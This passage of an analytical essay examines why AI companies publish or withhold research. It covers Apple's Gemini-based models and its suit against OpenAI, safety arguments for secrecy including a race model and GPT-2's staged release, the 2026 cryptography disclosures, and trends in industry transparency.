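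Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, opposed the release, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. heise online's *Apple wanted to make basic AI models open source* recounts his email to Ruoming Pang, who led the models team, in which he wrote that other companies already offered many open models. This was a reasonable response to concerns that outside researchers lacked models to study, but it did not address the team's own arguments, because research on another company's model would not show Apple's progress and might not improve Apple's models.

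The drop in performance may have been a stronger reason to refuse. Rivals could probably have learned little from small models weaker than their own, so the usual commercial argument for secrecy was not very strong here. Embarrassment was the more likely harm, because anyone with the weights could have compared the phone version with larger versions and with competitors' models, and published the results. Tilley and Ma name this as a consequence of releasing the models, but the reason Federighi is known to have given Pang was that enough open models already existed.

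In July 2025 Pang, who had joined Apple from Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021, left for Meta's new "superintelligence" team. Fortune (2025) called his departure another setback for Apple's struggling AI work. Other important members of the models group also went to Meta, which was offering very large salaries or share awards. Those offers could explain the departures, and researchers might also have left because Apple's models were behind those of its competitors. Apple's refusal to release the models may have contributed by denying the team an opportunity for public credit, but the departures could have happened without it.

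Relations inside the company stayed difficult. Apple put its AI organisation under Federighi in December 2025 and announced in January that it would use Google's models. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026) mentions that some members of the models team had taken certain remarks as criticism of their work. Even if Apple had agreed to the open release, it might still have lost staff who doubted that the company still wanted their models.

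### What Apple says about its work with Google

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on 12 January 2026. The next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", according to the joint statement published by Google (2026). The companies gave no financial or technical details, as *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* pointed out.

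In June, in a post on its machine learning website, Apple described five new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and did not mention Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Federighi told journalists at the time that Apple used none of Google's assistant. An assistant is a product built around a model, so his statement does not settle how much Apple relied on Gemini models to make its own.

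Apple's head of AI called the company's models distillation-based, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger one. The description suggests that Apple's models learned from Gemini's outputs, but outsiders cannot tell from it which Gemini model Apple used, how much of the training was distillation, or whether Apple started from any of Google's weights.

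Apple disclosed much more about its own engineering. The larger of the two on-device models, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, and a small part of the model processes each request and selects which other parts to load into working memory, so only one to four billion parameters are active at a time. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* (2026) traces this method, instruction-following pruning, to a paper that Apple researchers submitted in January 2025. Rivals could have read about the central idea more than a year before Apple announced the product.

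The post also contains test results, almost all of which compare Apple's new models with its older ones. Human graders preferred the main server model's answer on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 8.7%. That is a large improvement, but it does not show how the model compares with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Apple did not give the size of any server model or the amount of training data. It described its safety principles and some of its testing methods, but published no safety test results, which a system card would normally include. It promised a technical report later in the summer.

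In late October, the programmer Simon (2026) wrote in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had not published a model card (a short public description of a model) for Core Advanced. He made his own by observing the on-device model as it ran on his Mac. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, and he did not open the model's files. He recorded when the Mac read from storage, how much memory and power it used, and how the model answered.

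Simon's measurements supported Apple's main engineering claim. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety filters used about 2 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), while an open model of the same class used about 15. Apple's model came last of the four he tested on 20 mathematics problems, but Apple advises developers not to use it for basic mathematics.

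The only trace of Google he could measure was the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments a model reads. It had the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. This confirms that Apple used something of Google's, but a company can adopt another's tokenizer and still train the rest of the model itself.

Apple may be protecting its partner's secrets as well as its own. If it described exactly how it used Gemini, it might reveal how Google trains its models, which a contract of this kind would normally forbid. Apple also has a reputation to protect, since customers might think less of its AI if they knew how much came from a competitor. The public evidence does not show which reason mattered more.

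### The secrets in Apple's suit against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, the hardware company io Products, which OpenAI had bought, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. It accused them of stealing trade secrets to help OpenAI make consumer devices. In its complaint, Apple (2026) lists five groups of secrets:

- hardware engineering and product design
- manufacturing processes
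- components
- testing methods
- the supply chain and other business operations

AI appears in the list only once, as data on integrating AI and machine learning into Apple's hardware. Apple says its agreement with OpenAI to offer ChatGPT on Apple devices is not at issue. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also said that the dispute does not centre on the development of AI models.

Apple alleges that Liu, an electrical engineer, kept a work laptop when he left for OpenAI in January 2026 and used a security flaw to download dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests circuit boards. Apple also alleges that Tan, a former vice-president of product design who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews. It claims that its records of approaches its engineers tried and rejected are secrets too.

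To win, Apple has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It cites confidentiality agreements, code names, locked buildings and project files open only to staff who need them. Some of these measures now help its legal case but resemble practices that Bloomberg's sources criticised in 2015 and that may have slowed Apple's AI research. But the law does not require a company to isolate its research teams, so Apple could have relaxed that practice in AI without giving up protection for its hardware.

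More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley explained in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring them was legal in California, but that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem for OpenAI. By 30 November Apple had expanded its list of alleged secrets from 104 to at least 481. The list also covers product strategy, costs, sales and personnel information, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple alleges OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets in talent raid* (2026). Apple says that Tan copied files including mock-ups of possible future products and lists of employees' salaries and ratings.

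OpenAI denies Apple's allegations and filed counterclaims on 27 November. It says Apple rehired a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and learned OpenAI's plans for future devices from him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI also accuses Apple of looking at former employees' personal devices and accounts. Apple denies using the man to get confidential information and calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case. According to Faisal's *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (2026), the court has yet to decide whether the listed items are trade secrets and whether OpenAI took any, and the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027.

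The case suggests one reason Apple can publish AI research without much commercial harm. Much of its advantage lies in designing devices and making them in very large numbers, and a paper on training neural networks reveals little about how it does either. But Tan and Liu worked on hardware, and OpenAI wants to sell it, so a suit against them would concern hardware no matter how highly Apple valued its AI secrets.

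### Apple's seat at the Partnership

Apple has become more prominent in the Partnership on AI. Tom Gruber, who co-founded the company that created Siri, was Apple's first representative on the board. Jerremy Holland, a director of AI research at Apple, later took over the seat and now chairs the board. When he joined, the directors were split evenly between representatives of for-profit and non-profit organisations, and each founding company had a representative, according to the partnership's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*.

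As chair, Holland can influence a body that advises the whole industry, but his position does not oblige Apple to publish anything. When Apple announced its Google-based models in June 2026, it had belonged to the Partnership for more than nine years and had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2024, but it still did not explain what Google had contributed. Membership has not been enough to make Apple open about its most important models, although Apple might have published even less without it.

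## Whether safety justifies withholding research

AI companies also give safety as a reason for secrecy. The argument is that some findings would help people cause harm, that publication would give them to attackers before defenders could protect themselves, and that withholding them would delay misuse long enough to justify the loss to science. Each of these claims may be true of one finding and false of another, so the argument cannot justify secrecy in general.

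### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes when publishing research makes misuse more or less likely. Publication makes little difference if attackers would have discovered the finding themselves or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill, money or equipment to use it. It therefore gives the most help to attackers who can apply a finding but could not have made it. The form of the release also matters, because a skilled group can turn a published idea into working code, while a less skilled group needs the code and a group without much computing power needs the trained weights.

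How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many people will look for a remedy, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Publishing nuclear weapons research, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, would help attackers almost exclusively, because it would not help anyone build better shelters.

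Shevlane and Dafoe expect much AI misuse to be hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and no software update can change that. Programs that detect fakes help somewhat, but using them on phone calls might require surveillance, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. The 2019 paper on Grover, a model built to study machine-written fake news, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to recognise unless the detector had trained on many such examples.

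Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and do not measure how often this happens. The conclusion probably applies less to AI that finds software flaws, because developers can patch the flaws. They also leave out the benefits of publication to science and the economy, which could outweigh a small increase in misuse.

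### Objections to withholding

If another group is about to publish the same result, withholding it delays its release only briefly. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept this as a reason to publish, since every group could use the same excuse. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This works only if companies can coordinate, which an industry coalition could help them do. Withholding does not help against a hostile government that can make the discovery itself, but it may still stop the many attackers with fewer resources.

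Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, draw on computer security, where experts have long criticised protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to depending on it because the flaws remain and fewer people are looking for them.

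Their main example is anonymised data. Netflix and others released records about individuals after removing the names, and researchers then published ways to identify the people in them. Some experts had already voiced doubts, but organisations took the risk more seriously once they saw working attacks. The research also contributed to the development of differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a data release reveals about any one person.

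In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI researchers and companies develop a similar practice, but they describe difficulties particular to AI. If a model has memorised private information, for example, it is unclear whether the researcher should tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes. Hall and colleagues' argument supports giving outside experts access to AI systems. It is a weaker case for publishing dangerous findings when nobody can fix the problem, because coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that can be fixed.

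A third objection is that a company has a commercial reason to call a training method dangerous whether or not it is, because withholding the method also keeps it from competitors. The company's other actions give outsiders some evidence of its motive. A company worried about misuse can show the method to independent safety researchers in confidence and say what would have to change before it published. It would also withhold dangerous findings that have no commercial value. A company that wants only to protect its lead has much less reason to do any of this.

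### Safety findings and methods that increase capability

The case for secrecy differs between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more capable. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques as long as it does not reveal too much else. He suggests that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get clearer feedback when it fails at a task. Outside criticism should therefore improve safety work more than other research.

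Bostrom is more cautious about publishing algorithms and code. He expects it to bring near-term benefits, but he worries about the period just before someone builds AI that far exceeds human abilities. If many groups had the same methods by then, the leading group might be overtaken while pausing for six months to finish its safety work. He thinks openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare but may also intensify competition.

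A single result can improve both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also used the method in training ChatGPT.

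A policy of publishing safety research and withholding capability research would not have settled whether OpenAI should publish this method. Safety tests can raise the same problem. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus may have to specify which steps are difficult and what counts as a correct answer. A company can publish the score and show the questions only to trusted testers, but then most scientists cannot verify the score.

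### A model of the race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely.
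- µ is the top of that range. When it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

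Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both choose complete safety (s = 1). A team that lowers s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore keep s at 1, and there is no risk of disaster.

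If each team knows its own capability c but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of s = c/2. A team with the maximum capability of 2 chooses complete safety, while one with a capability of 1 sets s at 0.5 to improve its chances of winning. The more capable team still wins, and the average probability of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the result depends on the gap between them. The weaker team gains nothing from its rival's success, so it will accept almost any risk to get ahead. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level no higher than the gap. With a gap of 0.3, it cuts its safety to 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a gap of 1 or more, it can keep complete safety. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

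The table gives the probability of disaster for this case and three others, using the same formulas.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but companies test their own systems and cannot return to that state. By keeping quiet about its models, a company can at most move from the last column, where everyone's capabilities are known, to the one before it, where each team knows only its own. In the first case, that lowers the risk from 42% to 33%, whereas halving the enmity while everyone's capabilities remain known lowers it to 23%. With five teams,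 secrecy makes almost no difference, and in the last case it increases the risk. The model therefore supports secrecy about capabilities only weakly, and more strongly supports measures that give rivals a stake in each other's success.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one race with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. Every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. The teams know how much risk they are taking, but they cannot make a binding agreement to be careful. Outsiders cannot make a system safer, so the model leaves out the main benefit of publishing safety research.

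The information in the model also covers the teams' capabilities but not their methods. Publishing methods would probably reduce the differences between teams, which corresponds to a smaller µ and a higher risk. This is close to Bostrom's worry about openness. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technology could reduce enmity, and that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust each other. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work does not show whether such news also makes a company less careful.

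### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text. It released a small version but withheld the weights of the larger ones because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released larger versions over the following months, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

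The comparison with software flaws was imperfect because delaying publication of a flaw gives the developer time to write a patch, and no patch could fix readers' tendency to believe fluent text. OpenAI and its partners could use the delay only to study misuse and improve detection methods.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest model to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI's delay. He later justified releasing his own team's model in full by arguing that researchers needed such models to guard against misuse. The debate also led the Partnership on AI to consider how the field should publish risky research.

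For groups with the skill to use the students' model, the delay lasted about six months. When OpenAI released its own largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The original fear may have been exaggerated, but the delay may also have discouraged some attackers, and much misuse of this kind would be hard to detect. OpenAI's behaviour fits a real concern about safety fairly well. It explained the danger it feared and eventually released the weights, though it also gained much publicity.

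### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, although he expected safety to matter more later.

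"GPT-4 Technical Report" contained many test scores and a system card, which described harmful answers that an early version of the model had given. OpenAI withheld details of how it had made the model, but said it planned to share more technical information with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Using a full training recipe for a model like GPT-4 would have taken a great deal of expertise and computing power. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, withholding the recipe would have held back other large AI companies and some governments, but few ordinary criminals. Some of the missing details, such as the model's size, would have helped an attacker very little. Fear of direct misuse is therefore a poor explanation for much of the secrecy.

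Bostrom's argument about competition is a better safety reason for withholding research, because a leader with a larger lead can slow down more easily. But withholding research for this reason also serves the company's commercial interest. The argument also assumes that the leader will use its advantage to take more care, which secrecy does not guarantee.

The GPT-4 system card discussed the danger that the model would speed up the race. OpenAI had asked forecasters how to reduce this danger, and they predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would help. OpenAI said that concern about a race was one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch, but it did not wait the additional six months. In its announcement, it also told competitors how well GPT-4 performed, which is the kind of information that can increase risk in the race model.

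### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. They published some of these findings after showing them to experts, and withheld others.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found with the company's Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to government and industry partners. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication gave attackers little immediate help, and cryptographers learned about HAWK's weakness before people depended on it.

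Anthropic took a similar approach with its next results, which concern lattice cryptography, the basis of several new US standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signatures designed to resist future quantum computers). *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, says that the company shared the results with several of the group's members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. One of the four papers describes a quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

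Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack, and attackers could eventually benefit from that work. But the present danger is small, and publication lets cryptographers look for problems while organisations can still choose other systems. The two weeks of confidential review also did harm, because false rumours spread on social media that someone had broken RSA, one of the internet's main encryption methods.

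On 2 December, the US government's cyber policy office (ONCD), codebreaking agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affect cryptography in use. The agencies did not see "an immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. A British official confirmed the next day that the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

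Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported these weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The safety case for withholding is much stronger here than it was for GPT-4. Organisations can protect themselves by adopting the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, but switching takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. If they published an attack now, capable attackers could use it against anyone who had not yet switched. The companies also have little obvious commercial use for the attacks, although early news of them may improve their reputations and their relations with the government.

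However, withholding the research may not protect people for long. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too, though the joint statement does not say whether both found the same weakness. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, so switching to new standards will not protect messages they have already collected.

Partial disclosure has also caused confusion. In published guidance, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outside experts tried to work out what the NSA had left out. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software,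 inferred from the guidance that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption and signatures. A skilled attacker could follow the same clues, while many ordinary organisations could not tell which systems to replace first.

Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. He fears that panic will lead to a rushed, expensive change that causes failures in important systems. Other experts had urged calm but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Eight companies, including Apple, backed the government's call for a faster switch (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Their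 support may have helped make the warning credible, but it did not reveal what the weaknesses were.

Researchers can publish a flaw in one company's software soon after the company patches it. But no single company can replace the cryptography of the whole internet, and some organisations will take years longer than others to replace theirs. Someone therefore has to decide how many systems must be safe before other cryptographers can examine the attacks. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI are deciding this in consultation with the US government.

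## How openness at leading AI companies has changed since 2016

In 2016 the leading AI laboratories usually published how their best systems worked. By 2026 the largest American companies rarely did, although they published much more about safety tests. Companies moved both toward and away from releasing their models' weights. Anyone who claims that coalitions made their members either more or less open has to explain this pattern.

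### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The company has roughly followed that forecast. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the mix of its training text, but OpenAI did not release the weights. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 also omitted the model's size and training data, but included a system card.

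OpenAI later became somewhat more open with its model weights. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. It described their design but did not release the training data. Both were weaker than its best models, which it has kept closed.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had no comparable open period and has always kept the weights of its Claude models private. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It does publish long system cards and safety research, including methods for working out what happens inside a model. Bostrom recommends a similar division, but the policy also benefits Anthropic commercially, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from caution.

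### Meta and DeepSeek

For several years Meta was the most open of the large American companies. In July 2024 it released the weights of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, along with a paper of about ninety pages on how it had built the model. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 with open weights but no comparable paper. That July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence team, and kept the weights private, though it hoped to release later versions openly. Meta still relied on advertising, but it was now spending enormous sums on researchers and computing power, and may have felt it had more to lose by giving away the result.

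DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, publishes much more about its methods. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model gave the number of parameters (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips). At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that time would cost about $5.6 million. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so developing the model cost much more.

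A month later DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step. DeepSeek trained it by giving it questions with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever reasoning led to correct ones. DeepSeek's paper on R1 also described two approaches that had failed. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version, which included safety tests and gave the cost of turning V3 into R1 as $294,000. DeepSeek did not release its training data. In April 2026 it again published weights and a technical report, this time for preview versions of its V4 models.

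DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract talented people. A newcomer with few customers has less to protect than Google or OpenAI, so DeepSeek may become more secretive if it grows.

### Google DeepMind's rules on publishing

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and for years let it work much like a university laboratory. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to a count by the start-up Zeta Alpha quoted in Sifted. Some of its papers directly helped competitors. One from March 2022 showed that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, a finding any rival could use to plan its next model. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's own 280-billion-parameter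 model, Gopher, with about the same amount of computing.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers could hold a paper for up to six months if they considered its content strategic. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

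DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists three kinds:

- papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models
- comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors
- some papers on weaknesses in other companies' AI systems, which might have made DeepMind seem hostile

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that at least some of the papers on weaknesses in competitors' models were about OpenAI's. The usual commercial argument for secrecy applies only to papers with methods that rivals could copy. An unflattering comparison contains no such method, so blocking it protects Google's reputation. A paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models could have helped OpenAI and its customers, and DeepMind could have used coordinated disclosure.

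DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and began to put products ahead of research. The seven people are a small part of a large laboratory, and those who had left may have had grievances. The other outlets repeated the Financial Times's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently. But DeepMind's acknowledgment that its policy changed makes the general account credible, even if outsiders cannot tell how many papers the rules affected.

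Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. DeepMind had already become more cautious with AlphaFold. It released AlphaFold 2's code when it published the method in 2021. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code, and many scientists protested. DeepMind released the code six months later, for non-commercial use only.

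In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from California. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. That assurance does not settle whether managers will keep the publication rules. Three engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory, which would be unlikely to lead to looser rules.

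DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticising the company also limits what staff may say outside papers. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the ban. One said that staff who speak out are often the only way the public learns of harms. Google says it does not apply the ban to former employees (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026), but staff on older contracts still want Google to change those contracts. Even a clause that a court would not enforce may discourage people from speaking, and researchers whose managers have blocked their papers have few other ways to make their concerns public.

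### What conference papers show

Studies of conference papers cover far more researchers than the record of five companies. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. A Google language model read each paper and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it linked to its code, whether it used a public data set and whether it named the hardware. The researchers checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model's answer about code was right for 93%. They counted a paper as industry work if at least one author came from a company.

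Papers became much easier to check as the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Industry's share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. This does not establish that industry now publishes fewer papers, although Coakley and colleagues write that it does. The conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry's share would have had to fall by more than about 45% from its 2021 level for its number of papers to shrink.

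Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar turn by another method. They searched for company funding in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of their data. They suggest that large companies may be moving to their own channels. Their count is a lower limit because it misses papers that don't acknowledge their funders. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. Still, in both studies the turn came before the GPT-4 report and DeepMind's embargo, so neither can have started it.

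The papers that companies did publish became better documented relative to academic papers. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on seven items, at each conference and in each year. Academic papers usually did better until 2017, and industry papers did better more often from 2018. Over the whole period, industry led in 200 comparisons and academics in 177, a difference that could be due to chance. Industry's later advantage had little to do with sharing code. In 2022, academic papers linked to their code more often than industry papers at all five conferences, while industry papers more often explained details such as the split between training and test data.

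Coakley and colleagues suggest this may be because companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. Many "industry" papers also have academic authors. In an older, hand-labelled sample of 400 papers, 69 had an author from a company, but only 11 of those had no academic author. Academic co-authors may therefore account for some of the good documentation, although *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found that mixed teams tended to follow industry's practices more than universities'.

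### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Conference studies miss the technical reports and system cards that companies publish themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, covers these documents. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for each company's main model as of May 2025. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and the companies could then correct mistakes or publish more information.

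The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The table gives the percentage of indicators that five companies met in four topics, and the change in their total scores.

| Company and model | Computing power | Basic model information | Risks | Safety measures in the model | Change in total since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | −14 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% | −5 |
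| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% | −6 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 75% | 20% | 0% | −29 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% | First scored in 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more about risks and safeguards than about how they had built their models, and DeepSeek did the opposite. Although DeepSeek released its model's weights, its total was only 32, partly because it published almost nothing about how people used the model or how the company monitored for misuse.

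The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter, and left only nine unchanged. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, whose scores ranged from 14 to 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

Some of the decline was real, however. Fewer companies described the stages in which they trained their models. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

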